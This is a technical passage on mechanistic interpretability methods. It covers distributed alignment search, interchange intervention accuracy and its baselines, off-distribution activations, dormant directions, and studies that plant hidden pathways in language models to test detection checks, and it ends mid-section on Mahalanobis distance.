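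A variant of the addition example shows why a rotation can help. Let the last step be multiplication, so that the algorithm outputs S × c. Suppose a layer has two neurons,

h₁ = (S + c)/√2 and h₂ = (S − c)/√2

and the later layers compute (h₁² − h₂²)/2, which equals S × c. The base input has S = 3 and c = 3, and the source has S = 9 and c = 6, so swapping S should give 9 × 3 = 27.

| What the researcher swaps | √2 · (h₁, h₂) after the swap | Output |
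|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6, 0) | 9 |
| First neuron | (15, 0) | 56.25 |
| Second neuron | (6, 3) | 6.75 |
| Both neurons | (15, 3) | 54 |
| The direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals S | (12, 6) | 27 |

No choice of neurons to swap gives 27. But if the researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, S becomes a single coordinate, which the researcher can swap by itself.

In a real network, the researcher doesn't know the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write out the procedure for a general invertible matrix. With a rotation R, it goes as follows:

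1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and save the activations h_base and h_source at one layer. Each is a vector of d numbers.
2. Multiply both by R, a d × d orthogonal matrix, which changes the axes but preserves lengths and angles.
3. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation, then rotate back:

   h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

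Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the k swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere.
4. Write h_new into the base run and let the later layers recompute.
5. Compute the counterfactual label y, the algorithm's output on the base input with the variable set to its source value. Adjust R to make y more probable.

Over N pairs with base inputs xₙ, training minimises

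L(R) = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, h_new,ₙ)

The gradient passes through all the later layers, but training updates only R. The model's weights stay frozen because updating them could teach the model the algorithm under test. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. To test several variables, the researcher assigns each one its own block of coordinates and can give each its own source input.

DAS resembles training a linear probe because both learn directions from labelled examples. A probe's labels are the variable's values, while DAS uses the outputs that the network should give after a swap. If later layers completely ignore a direction, swapping along it doesn't change the output, so the direction fails on pairs where the answer should change.

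The learned direction may not be the only one that works. In the earlier probing example, the activation was (z, 3z) and the next layer read only the first coordinate. Swapping along (1, 0) changes the output correctly, and so does swapping along (1, 3). Every ordinary activation lies along (1, 3), so that swap replaces both coordinates. A perfect IIA for (1, 3) therefore wouldn't show that the network uses the second coordinate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that the alignment between a network and an algorithm is not unique.

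The researcher must also choose the layer, the token position and k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how language models choose pronouns, notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over k. If k is too small, the swap may miss part of the variable, while a large k brings in other information from the source, and at k = d the swap replaces the entire activation.

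### From Alpaca to current models

In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The version they used, Boundless DAS, learns the number of swapped coordinates during training. The task was to determine whether a price lies between two numbers. A natural algorithm uses two true-or-false variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit, and outputs yes if both are true. Lin and Liu summarise the result as an alignment between Alpaca and algorithms with two true-or-false variables.

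This showed that researchers could use the method on a language model, not only on small networks trained for a single task. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns one narrow task in a model far behind current ones. Lin and Liu also point out that the work did not list two assumptions behind such claims: that the correspondence still holds under intervention, and that gradient descent found a real alignment rather than a statistical artefact.

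Later work offers a better check on the second assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. In the price task, the amounts might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had fitted the new input into the algorithm they already used. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a high IIA on familiar prompts, because nobody trained the map to produce it.

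The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods for locating an algorithm's variables in language models. DAS performed best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it trains on counterfactual labels, which sparse autoencoders do not use. The result supports using DAS to locate a variable that the researcher has already named, but it provides little evidence about which method is best for discovering unknown variables.

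### Why a flexible map can match almost any algorithm

DAS normally uses a rotation to convert activations into new coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function φ. Its inverse converts the activations back after the swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if φ is unrestricted, almost any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

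The multiplication example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, S and P, where P is the finished product S × c, and the later layers output P without using S. Overwriting S then has no effect. Let φ(S, P) = (S, P/S), which is invertible as long as S is not zero. The new coordinates are S and c. For the base input they are (3, 3), and swapping in the source's S gives (9, 3). The inverse of φ multiplies these numbers to get P = 27, which the network outputs.

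The test gives perfect IIA for every pair, but φ's inverse, not the network, does the multiplication after the swap. A rotation could not do this multiplication, because the change in P that the swap requires depends on c.

The general theorem has five premises:

| Premise | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | True for text, since every prompt is a finite string |
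| Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer | Almost certain for a randomly initialised transformer with exact arithmetic |
| From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | May fail in theory for large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for a large network and a reasonable algorithm |
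| The network solves the task | Usual for a network that someone wants to explain |

If the second premise holds, an activation identifies the whole input. A sufficiently flexible φ can therefore compute the algorithm's variables from any layer and store them in separate coordinates, keeping the rest of the information in the remaining ones. The third premise guarantees that some activation leads to the output the algorithm predicts after a swap, so φ's inverse can return that activation. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so they also tested whether training could find one.

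The first experiment used a network with three hidden layers, trained on hierarchical equality with vectors instead of shapes. With a rotation as φ, IIA was substantially lower in the third layer, which suggested that the algorithm's variables were easier to manipulate earlier in the network. With a ten-layer reversible network as φ, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer distinguished earlier layers from later ones. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

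Flexible maps also made it harder to tell algorithms apart. In one logic task, a network could compute the answer as "(A and B) or (B and C)" or as the equivalent "B and (A or C)". Rotations gave these two algorithms different scores, especially in later layers, but the reversible network gave both almost perfect scores everywhere.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using IOI prompts and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second name introduced. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet a reversible network achieved perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer reversible network kept IIA near 100% throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations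 achieved high IIA only towards the end of training and followed the model's performance much more closely.

These experiments drop the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task. They show that when the map is flexible, a high IIA can reflect what the map has learned instead of what the network computes.

### Restricting the map or testing whether it generalises

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This rules out the multiplication trick, and the Pythia results suggest that rotations better distinguish trained models from untrained ones. But in some of the Pythia experiments, a rotation gave a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that the rotation may also have learned part of the task.

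A restriction can also hide real variables. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a rotation may fail to isolate it, and the researcher may wrongly reject a correct algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in this way, but they know of no confirmed case in a pretrained large language model. Rotations are therefore a reasonable default for language models, though a low IIA doesn't prove that the variable is absent. Sutter and colleagues make a similar recommendation, but say they cannot formally justify their inclination to trust the linear results.

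Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who worried that loose definitions of computation would let almost any physical system implement almost any program. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map makes the interventions agree, but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help us do so.

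Sutter and colleagues have some evidence for this view. In their main IOI experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they tested on new names instead, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible network still reached perfect IIA and the rotation did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

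This control is useful, but the model it rejected had random weights, and there is little reason to interpret such a model. The control did not show that a flexible map can identify which of several algorithms a trained model uses. Doing so still seems to require a restricted map.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that the problematic maps are hard to learn, since even multi-layer reversible networks failed to find them. In the main results of Sutter and colleagues, that failure occurred with only one algorithm, which copies the first input vector and computes everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. The reversible networks usually succeeded with the other algorithms, so researchers can't rely on the difficulty of training to rule out bad maps.

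### What a single IIA figure leaves out

An IIA of 85% can be impressive or almost meaningless, depending on what a poor explanation would score. In the logic task above, Sutter and colleagues chose pairs so that the swap should change the output half of the time, which makes 50% the score for doing nothing. If the same kind of map reaches 80% on an untrained network, 80% is the more relevant baseline. The score can be rescaled as

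(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With an IIA of 85%, this gives 0.70 for a baseline of 50% and 0.25 for a baseline of 80%.

The choice of swaps can matter even more. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* tests simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version keeps some of the 512 units in one layer, and each swap replaces the values of a random selection of the kept units with their values from another image. The researcher sets the probability p that each kept unit's value is replaced.

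| How the 256 remaining units are produced | IIA at p = 0.1 | IIA at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

The simplified networks are the same in both columns. At p = 0.1, keeping random units gives an IIA above 95%, so a high IIA is weak evidence that a method found the right units. A score of 98.4% can't be interpreted without the score for random units at the same p.

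Sampling error is another problem, especially because researchers often look at the results while an experiment is running. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a number of tests fixed in advance. If the researcher checks repeatedly and stops when the score looks good, the chance of a false claim rises. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes intervals that cover the true score at every point in the experiment simultaneously, with probability 1 − δ. The simplest version after n tests is

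average score ± √(log(2/δₙ) / (2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

The values of δₙ add up to δ over all n, so the total risk of error is at most δ however often the researcher looks. For δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 tests is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 when the number of tests is fixed in advance. A second version of the interval adapts to how much the scores vary and is often much narrower. For the merged units at p = 0.1, it needed 93 tests to establish that the IIA was at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,219.

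The intervals also let the researcher deliberately look for failures. Suppose 90% of the pairs in the target population are easy and the network passes on all of them, while 10% are hard and it passes on 40% of those. The true IIA is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. If the researcher samples hard pairs half of the time, the unweighted average falls to 0.70. The correction weights each result by its type's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for easy pairs and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for hard ones. The average then returns to 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.94.

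The researcher draws a fixed share of the tests from the original population to keep any single weight from becoming too large. This sampling helps find counterexamples, but it can take more tests to confirm a high score. In one case, it took 131 tests instead of 64.

These bounds show how precisely the researcher has measured the IIA for a stated set of inputs and swaps. An excellent score with a very narrow interval does not establish that the algorithm is the right one, because a flexible map fitted to an untrained network could produce the same result.

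### When to use interchange interventions

Interchange interventions are appropriate when researchers can write an explicit algorithm, compute its output after any swap, and name a variable whose value changes that output. Arithmetic, comparisons and indirect object identification (IOI) meet these conditions. Open-ended writing usually does not, because there is no agreed algorithm for computing the counterfactual labels. For a task like that, ablation or path patching can still show which components matter.

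The researcher should choose the algorithm before seeing the results. Trying five algorithms at each of 12 layers gives 60 chances to find a high score, and varying k gives many more. If a search is unavoidable, the researcher should select the candidate on one set of pairs and measure its IIA on a separate set, preferably one with new names or templates.

Some source inputs should change only one variable, because a failure is then easier to interpret. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the sources (4, 2, 3), (1, 5, 3) and (1, 2, 6) each change one number. If the activation holds a + b, the outputs should be 9, 9 and 6. An output of 9 for the last source would mean that the activation also carries c. Changing one variable at a time is harder with language, where changing the giver in an IOI prompt changes both which name repeats and where that name first appears.

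The type of map is also part of the hypothesis. For language models, a rotation is the sensible first choice, and running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model provides a control. DAS also assumes that the swapped activation resembles one the network could produce by itself. This matters because a subspace patch can succeed through directions that are normally dormant.

If the researcher already has a candidate activation, each test takes one run on the source and one on the base, and the researcher can reuse the source activations. DAS takes much more compute because it trains a new map for every layer, position and value of k, with gradients passing through the later part of the model. In their Pythia experiments, Sutter and colleagues used two passes over a million interventions for each map. It is usually worth testing individual heads or whole activations first, and using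 DAS when the variable seems to be present but mixed with others.

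## Off-distribution activations and hidden pathways

Swapping a learned direction and setting a head's output to zero both rely on the assumption that the network's behavior in the altered state shows how it works without intervention. Grant and colleagues call this assumption fundamental but often untested, and cite patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

The assumption can fail when an intervention creates an off-distribution activation, one that the model does not produce on ordinary inputs. Such an activation may disrupt the later computation. It may also produce the expected output through a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The second failure is harder to notice because the experiment seems to have worked.

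### Unnatural activations and unnatural combinations

An activation can be unnatural by itself, as zero and the mean are for a component that only ever outputs 4 or 6.

A combination of activations can also be unnatural even when each activation is normal on its own. Suppose two heads encode the same fact, so their outputs are always (0, 0) or (1, 1). If both output 1 and we replace the first head's output with a 0 from another run, we get (0, 1), a pair that never occurs on real text. Ablating everything outside a circuit distorts the context in which the circuit runs, which creates many such combinations.

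| What the researcher writes in | Is the activation natural by itself? | Does it fit the rest of the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Only if ordinary values lie near zero | Often not |
| Mean | Only if ordinary values cluster around it | Often not |
| Optimised constant | Not necessarily | Often not |
| A whole activation from another input | Yes | More likely if the two prompts are similar |
| One direction of an activation from another input | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
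| A clean activation, in a run with noisy token vectors | Yes | No, because the rest of the run is responding to noise |

Using a whole natural activation therefore removes only the first problem. Spoofing also remains possible, because the activation can give later layers wrong information about the input.

### Gaussian noise against token swaps

Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, as causal tracing does, with replacing those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, so the model had never received such inputs in training, whereas the prompts with replaced tokens were ordinary sentences.

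Their first test used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL. They restored a window of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts, but the peak was hardly visible with swaps. Across the window sizes they tried, noise gave a peak two to five times higher than swaps did.

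One experiment on the IOI task either added noise to the embedding of the second "John" or replaced the name with "Mary". Head L0H10 normally helps the model notice that "John" repeats. Under noise, it appeared to work against the right answer when the metric was probability or KL divergence. It never appeared to do so when the name was replaced. L0H10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared.

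The noise also changed the Name Mover Heads' attention. On clean prompts, they put an average weight of 0.58 on "Mary". After a swap, they kept the same pattern with the names reversed, but with noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". This is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because a working model might also attend to both names when it lacks information about which one repeats. Stronger evidence came when Zhang and Nanda restored the S-Inhibition Heads' clean values, which should direct the Name Movers away from the repeated name. The normalised effect was 1.04 with swaps, a full recovery, but only 0.49 with noise.

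Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always exaggerate effects, since swaps gave more concentrated ones on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, and noise only when no similar tokens of the same length exist.

### How a patch can switch on a dormant direction

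Even with two ordinary prompts, a patch along a single direction can go wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers, and outputs x again:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + 1h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second, h₂, would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Now patch from the input 5 into a run on the input 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant numbers:

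1. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) in the run on 1 and (5, 0, 5) in the run on 5.
2. Their projections on v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v to the first activation adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output matches what a successful swap of x should produce, although the patch did not change h₃. The difference in h₁ determined how far the patch moved the activations along v, and this movement switched on h₂. Patching only h₁ or only h₂ would have left the output at 1.

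Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation, three quarters of the total, have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the layer-8 MLP for information about the repeated name's position. This layer lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, and the earlier circuit analysis had found that it contributes little.

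They measured the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream, after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
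| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction seems to remove almost half of the logit difference, but most of that effect disappears without the ignored part. Patching the whole layer slightly helps the model get the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect without the ignored part. Every part of the residual stream is visible to at least one later head, so for that column Makelov and colleagues counted as "read" only what the queries of the three Name Mover Heads can read.

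Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the result doesn't depend on the learned weights. They expect similar directions in almost any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The layer's input contains the signal, so some ignored direction will probably vary with it. The layer can also write in nearly any direction of the stream, so some dormant direction can imitate the signal.

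The same mechanism may explain why earlier researchers could make a model state a different fact by changing one MLP layer's weights, even when that layer didn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that for many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. The intervention stops working when they remove the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where the model stores a fact.

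### The reply, and what remains disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions are common in MLP layers but reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions are facts about the geometry of a network's representations, and interpretability methods should be able to find them.

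They first apply the test to the toy network, where the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is obviously correct. The component of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching 5 into 1 with this component gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test rejects the correct direction.

This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also passes the test once rescaled, because the network has a single output and every direction that affects it has the same readable part. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, and an MLP layer with 768 outputs is a fairer case.

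Their second objection is that the IOI effect is too small. The patch along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 small solves the task about 92% of the time, so Wu and colleagues think the search found nothing. They point out that a logit difference can shrink by half without changing the answer. For example, if a patch reduces the probability of one name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name halves but its prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection. They argued that several heads in the IOI circuit contribute to the same signal, so a component matters if patching it consistently halves the logit difference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

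Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction may therefore have learned only to return the other prompt's answer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names, objects and templates for testing.

The two groups largely agree about what happens inside GPT-2 small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about position. The two groups disagree about how to describe a direction that works only when someone patches it. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a "true" explanation, and that rotating the toy network's hidden activations makes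 the misleading direction look like the real one. They still argue that the MLP probably doesn't contain two meaningful signals that cancel almost perfectly, especially since the same would have to hold for nearly every such layer.

Makelov and colleagues have the better case when the claim is about what the model normally does, because a patch that depends on a normally dormant direction doesn't support that claim. If the claim is only that someone could control the output from this layer, the dormant direction is a real discovery. Neither paper establishes how often dormant directions mislead researchers in practice, especially when a search reports a high interchange accuracy.

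### Swapping coordinates leaves the natural range

Makelov and colleagues describe one way in which a patch can leave the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues prove that leaving it is almost unavoidable for a researcher who swaps some coordinates and keeps the rest. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two activations, c + u and c + v, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result differs from the centre by (u₁, v₂), so its distance from the centre is

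√(u₁² + v₂²)

In a disc of radius r centered at zero, u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r) both lie on the edge. Combining them gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center, about 41% farther out than the edge.

Similar pairs exist for nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. In DAS, these are the rotated axes, so a good rotation could in principle avoid the problem, but only if the variables vary independently.

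The proof shows that unnatural combinations will occur if a researcher tries enough pairs, but it doesn't show that they are frequent. So Grant and colleagues also measured how far altered activations diverge from natural ones under three common methods. These were adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their published results wrong.

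### When divergence does harm

Divergence is harmless to a claim about a layer's output if the later computation doesn't depend on it. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the output, because W(h + v) = Wh. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only some feature of the activation. If they use only the sign of a number, replacing 5 with 2 doesn't change the behaviour, even though it may create a combination of values that never otherwise occurs.

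Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it switches on a hidden pathway, or when it causes a change in behaviour that the experiment doesn't reveal. They illustrate the hidden pathway with a circuit that reads four numbers and has three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the units add up to more than zero. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The class-A mean minus the class-B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this to each class-B activation.

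| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both patched activations as A, so the patch has a perfect success rate. But the first succeeds only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural activation. When Grant and colleagues move that activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the network no longer classifies it as A. That mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is also the class-A average. It scores zero even though both activations in the average score above zero, so averages also require care.

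Grant and colleagues then add a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the patch, the network classifies the first class-B case as A when the context number is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. Without the patch, it classifies the case as C only when the number is above 1.25. A researcher who tested only small values would see the patch succeed and miss this change, which they call a dormant behavioural change. Finding every such change would require testing all possible contexts.

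Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Unit 3 invalidates a conclusion about how the network normally recognises class A, but not the conclusion that adding this vector makes the network classify the input as A.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of DAS. For each swap, they collect natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and average them to get a target t. If ĥ is the activation after the swap, the extra term is

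½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

The loss term is small when the swapped activation is close to the target and points the same way. Adding it with a small weight to Boundless DAS training on a 7-billion-parameter model reduced divergence while maintaining interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a modified version of the term alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS training, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The directions found with the modified term also transferred better to classes left out of training.

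Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. The term penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike, and an activation can lie close to natural ones and still switch on a hidden pathway. They tested the modified version only on simple synthetic data and had no general way to tell whether an experiment's divergence was harmful.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the checks

Testing a method for detecting hidden pathways requires a model whose hidden pathways are already known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, create such models by adding pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each added unit responds to one direction in a later MLP layer's input, and its threshold is slightly higher than any value the benchmark prompts produce along that direction. If those values never exceed 4, for instance, the threshold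 might be 4.5. The unit then stays off for every benchmark prompt, but an intervention that raises the value to 5 turns it on.

The models' answers on the benchmark prompts therefore stay the same. To label an intervention, Liu and Chen repeat it with the planted pathways turned off. If the first run gave the expected answer and the repeat flips it, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, mainly on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun.

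There are four kinds of pathway. The first uses new units that are otherwise silent, the second drives a single existing neuron, and the third spreads its effect over 64 existing neurons. The fourth, called in-range, uses 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

They then used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to score how well several checks picked out the wrong-mechanism successes from all successes. Two of the checks measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural activation. The local-PCA distance is how far the activation lies outside the main directions in which its 30 nearest natural neighbours vary.

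Both distances failed to identify the wrong-mechanism successes. On the pronoun task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and kind of pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On agreement they never exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

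Their own check looks at the later layers instead:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every one of these neurons to its range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

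Suppose the intervention gives a logit difference of 3, clamping reduces it to 0.5, and the typical value is 2.5. The score is then (3 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 1. A harmless change that has no effect on later layers scores zero, because it does not change the clamped neurons.

These are the results on the pronoun task for the two largest models:

| Check (AUROC among successes) | Pythia 6.9B, 64 neurons | Pythia 6.9B, in-range | Qwen2.5 7B, 64 neurons | Qwen2.5 7B, in-range |
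|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Clamping | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Projecting onto nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the first three kinds of pathway in every model. High scores are expected here, because those pathways push neurons outside their natural ranges and clamping removes such values. Liu and Chen treat these results as sanity checks. On the in-range pathways, which are the real test, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 in the two Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. On pronouns in Qwen, no check was reliably better than chance.

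### Trained searches find hidden pathways

Copying whole activations between runs might switch on a hidden pathway by accident, but a training procedure can find one systematically because it keeps whatever produces the right output. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the first three kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. The proportion was lower where the model's own signal was strong. On subject–verb agreement, it was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

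They also ran a restricted search that excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. On pronouns in GPT-2 small, the search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples, always through the planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model also stores gender in the remaining directions.

The risk depends partly on the strength of the swap. Liu and Chen took directions trained on unmodified models and applied them at 0.2 to 4 times the strength of an ordinary swap. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the pronoun successes then depended mainly on the first three kinds of pathway, even though these had not appeared during training. This is a reason to worry about experiments that multiply features by large factors.

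On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the proportion of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. For the restricted search, more than 90% of the successes that remained under the penalty still relied on the pathways. The penalty can redirect a search towards the model's own mechanism only if the directions being searched contain it. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on the larger models.

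### How often it happens in unmodified models

Tests with planted pathways show whether a check can detect such pathways, but don't measure how common they are. Liu and Chen therefore applied clamping to unmodified models and measured the share of successes with a score above 1, meaning that unusual neuron values contributed more than a typical natural logit difference. For whole-activation patching, average differences and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia, and zero in Qwen.

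Restricted searches gave similar results in most cases. In Pythia 6.9B, a search that excluded both the most variable direction and the direction ordinary DAS had found still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of these successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, so success in a restricted search doesn't by itself indicate a hidden pathway.

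Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. In the same search on subject–verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes (32%) had scores above 1, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when the search excluded the four most variable directions. All of these cases occurred at the final token. Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because they can't know the true mechanism in an unmodified model and because clamping may trigger compensation that distorts the score.

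The low rates elsewhere are also limited evidence against hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. The results suggest that common interventions on these simple tasks rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their normal ranges, but they provide little evidence about unusual combinations of in-range values. Clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention.

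### Checks a researcher can run

Several current tools use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account that activations vary more in some directions than in others. For natural activations with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

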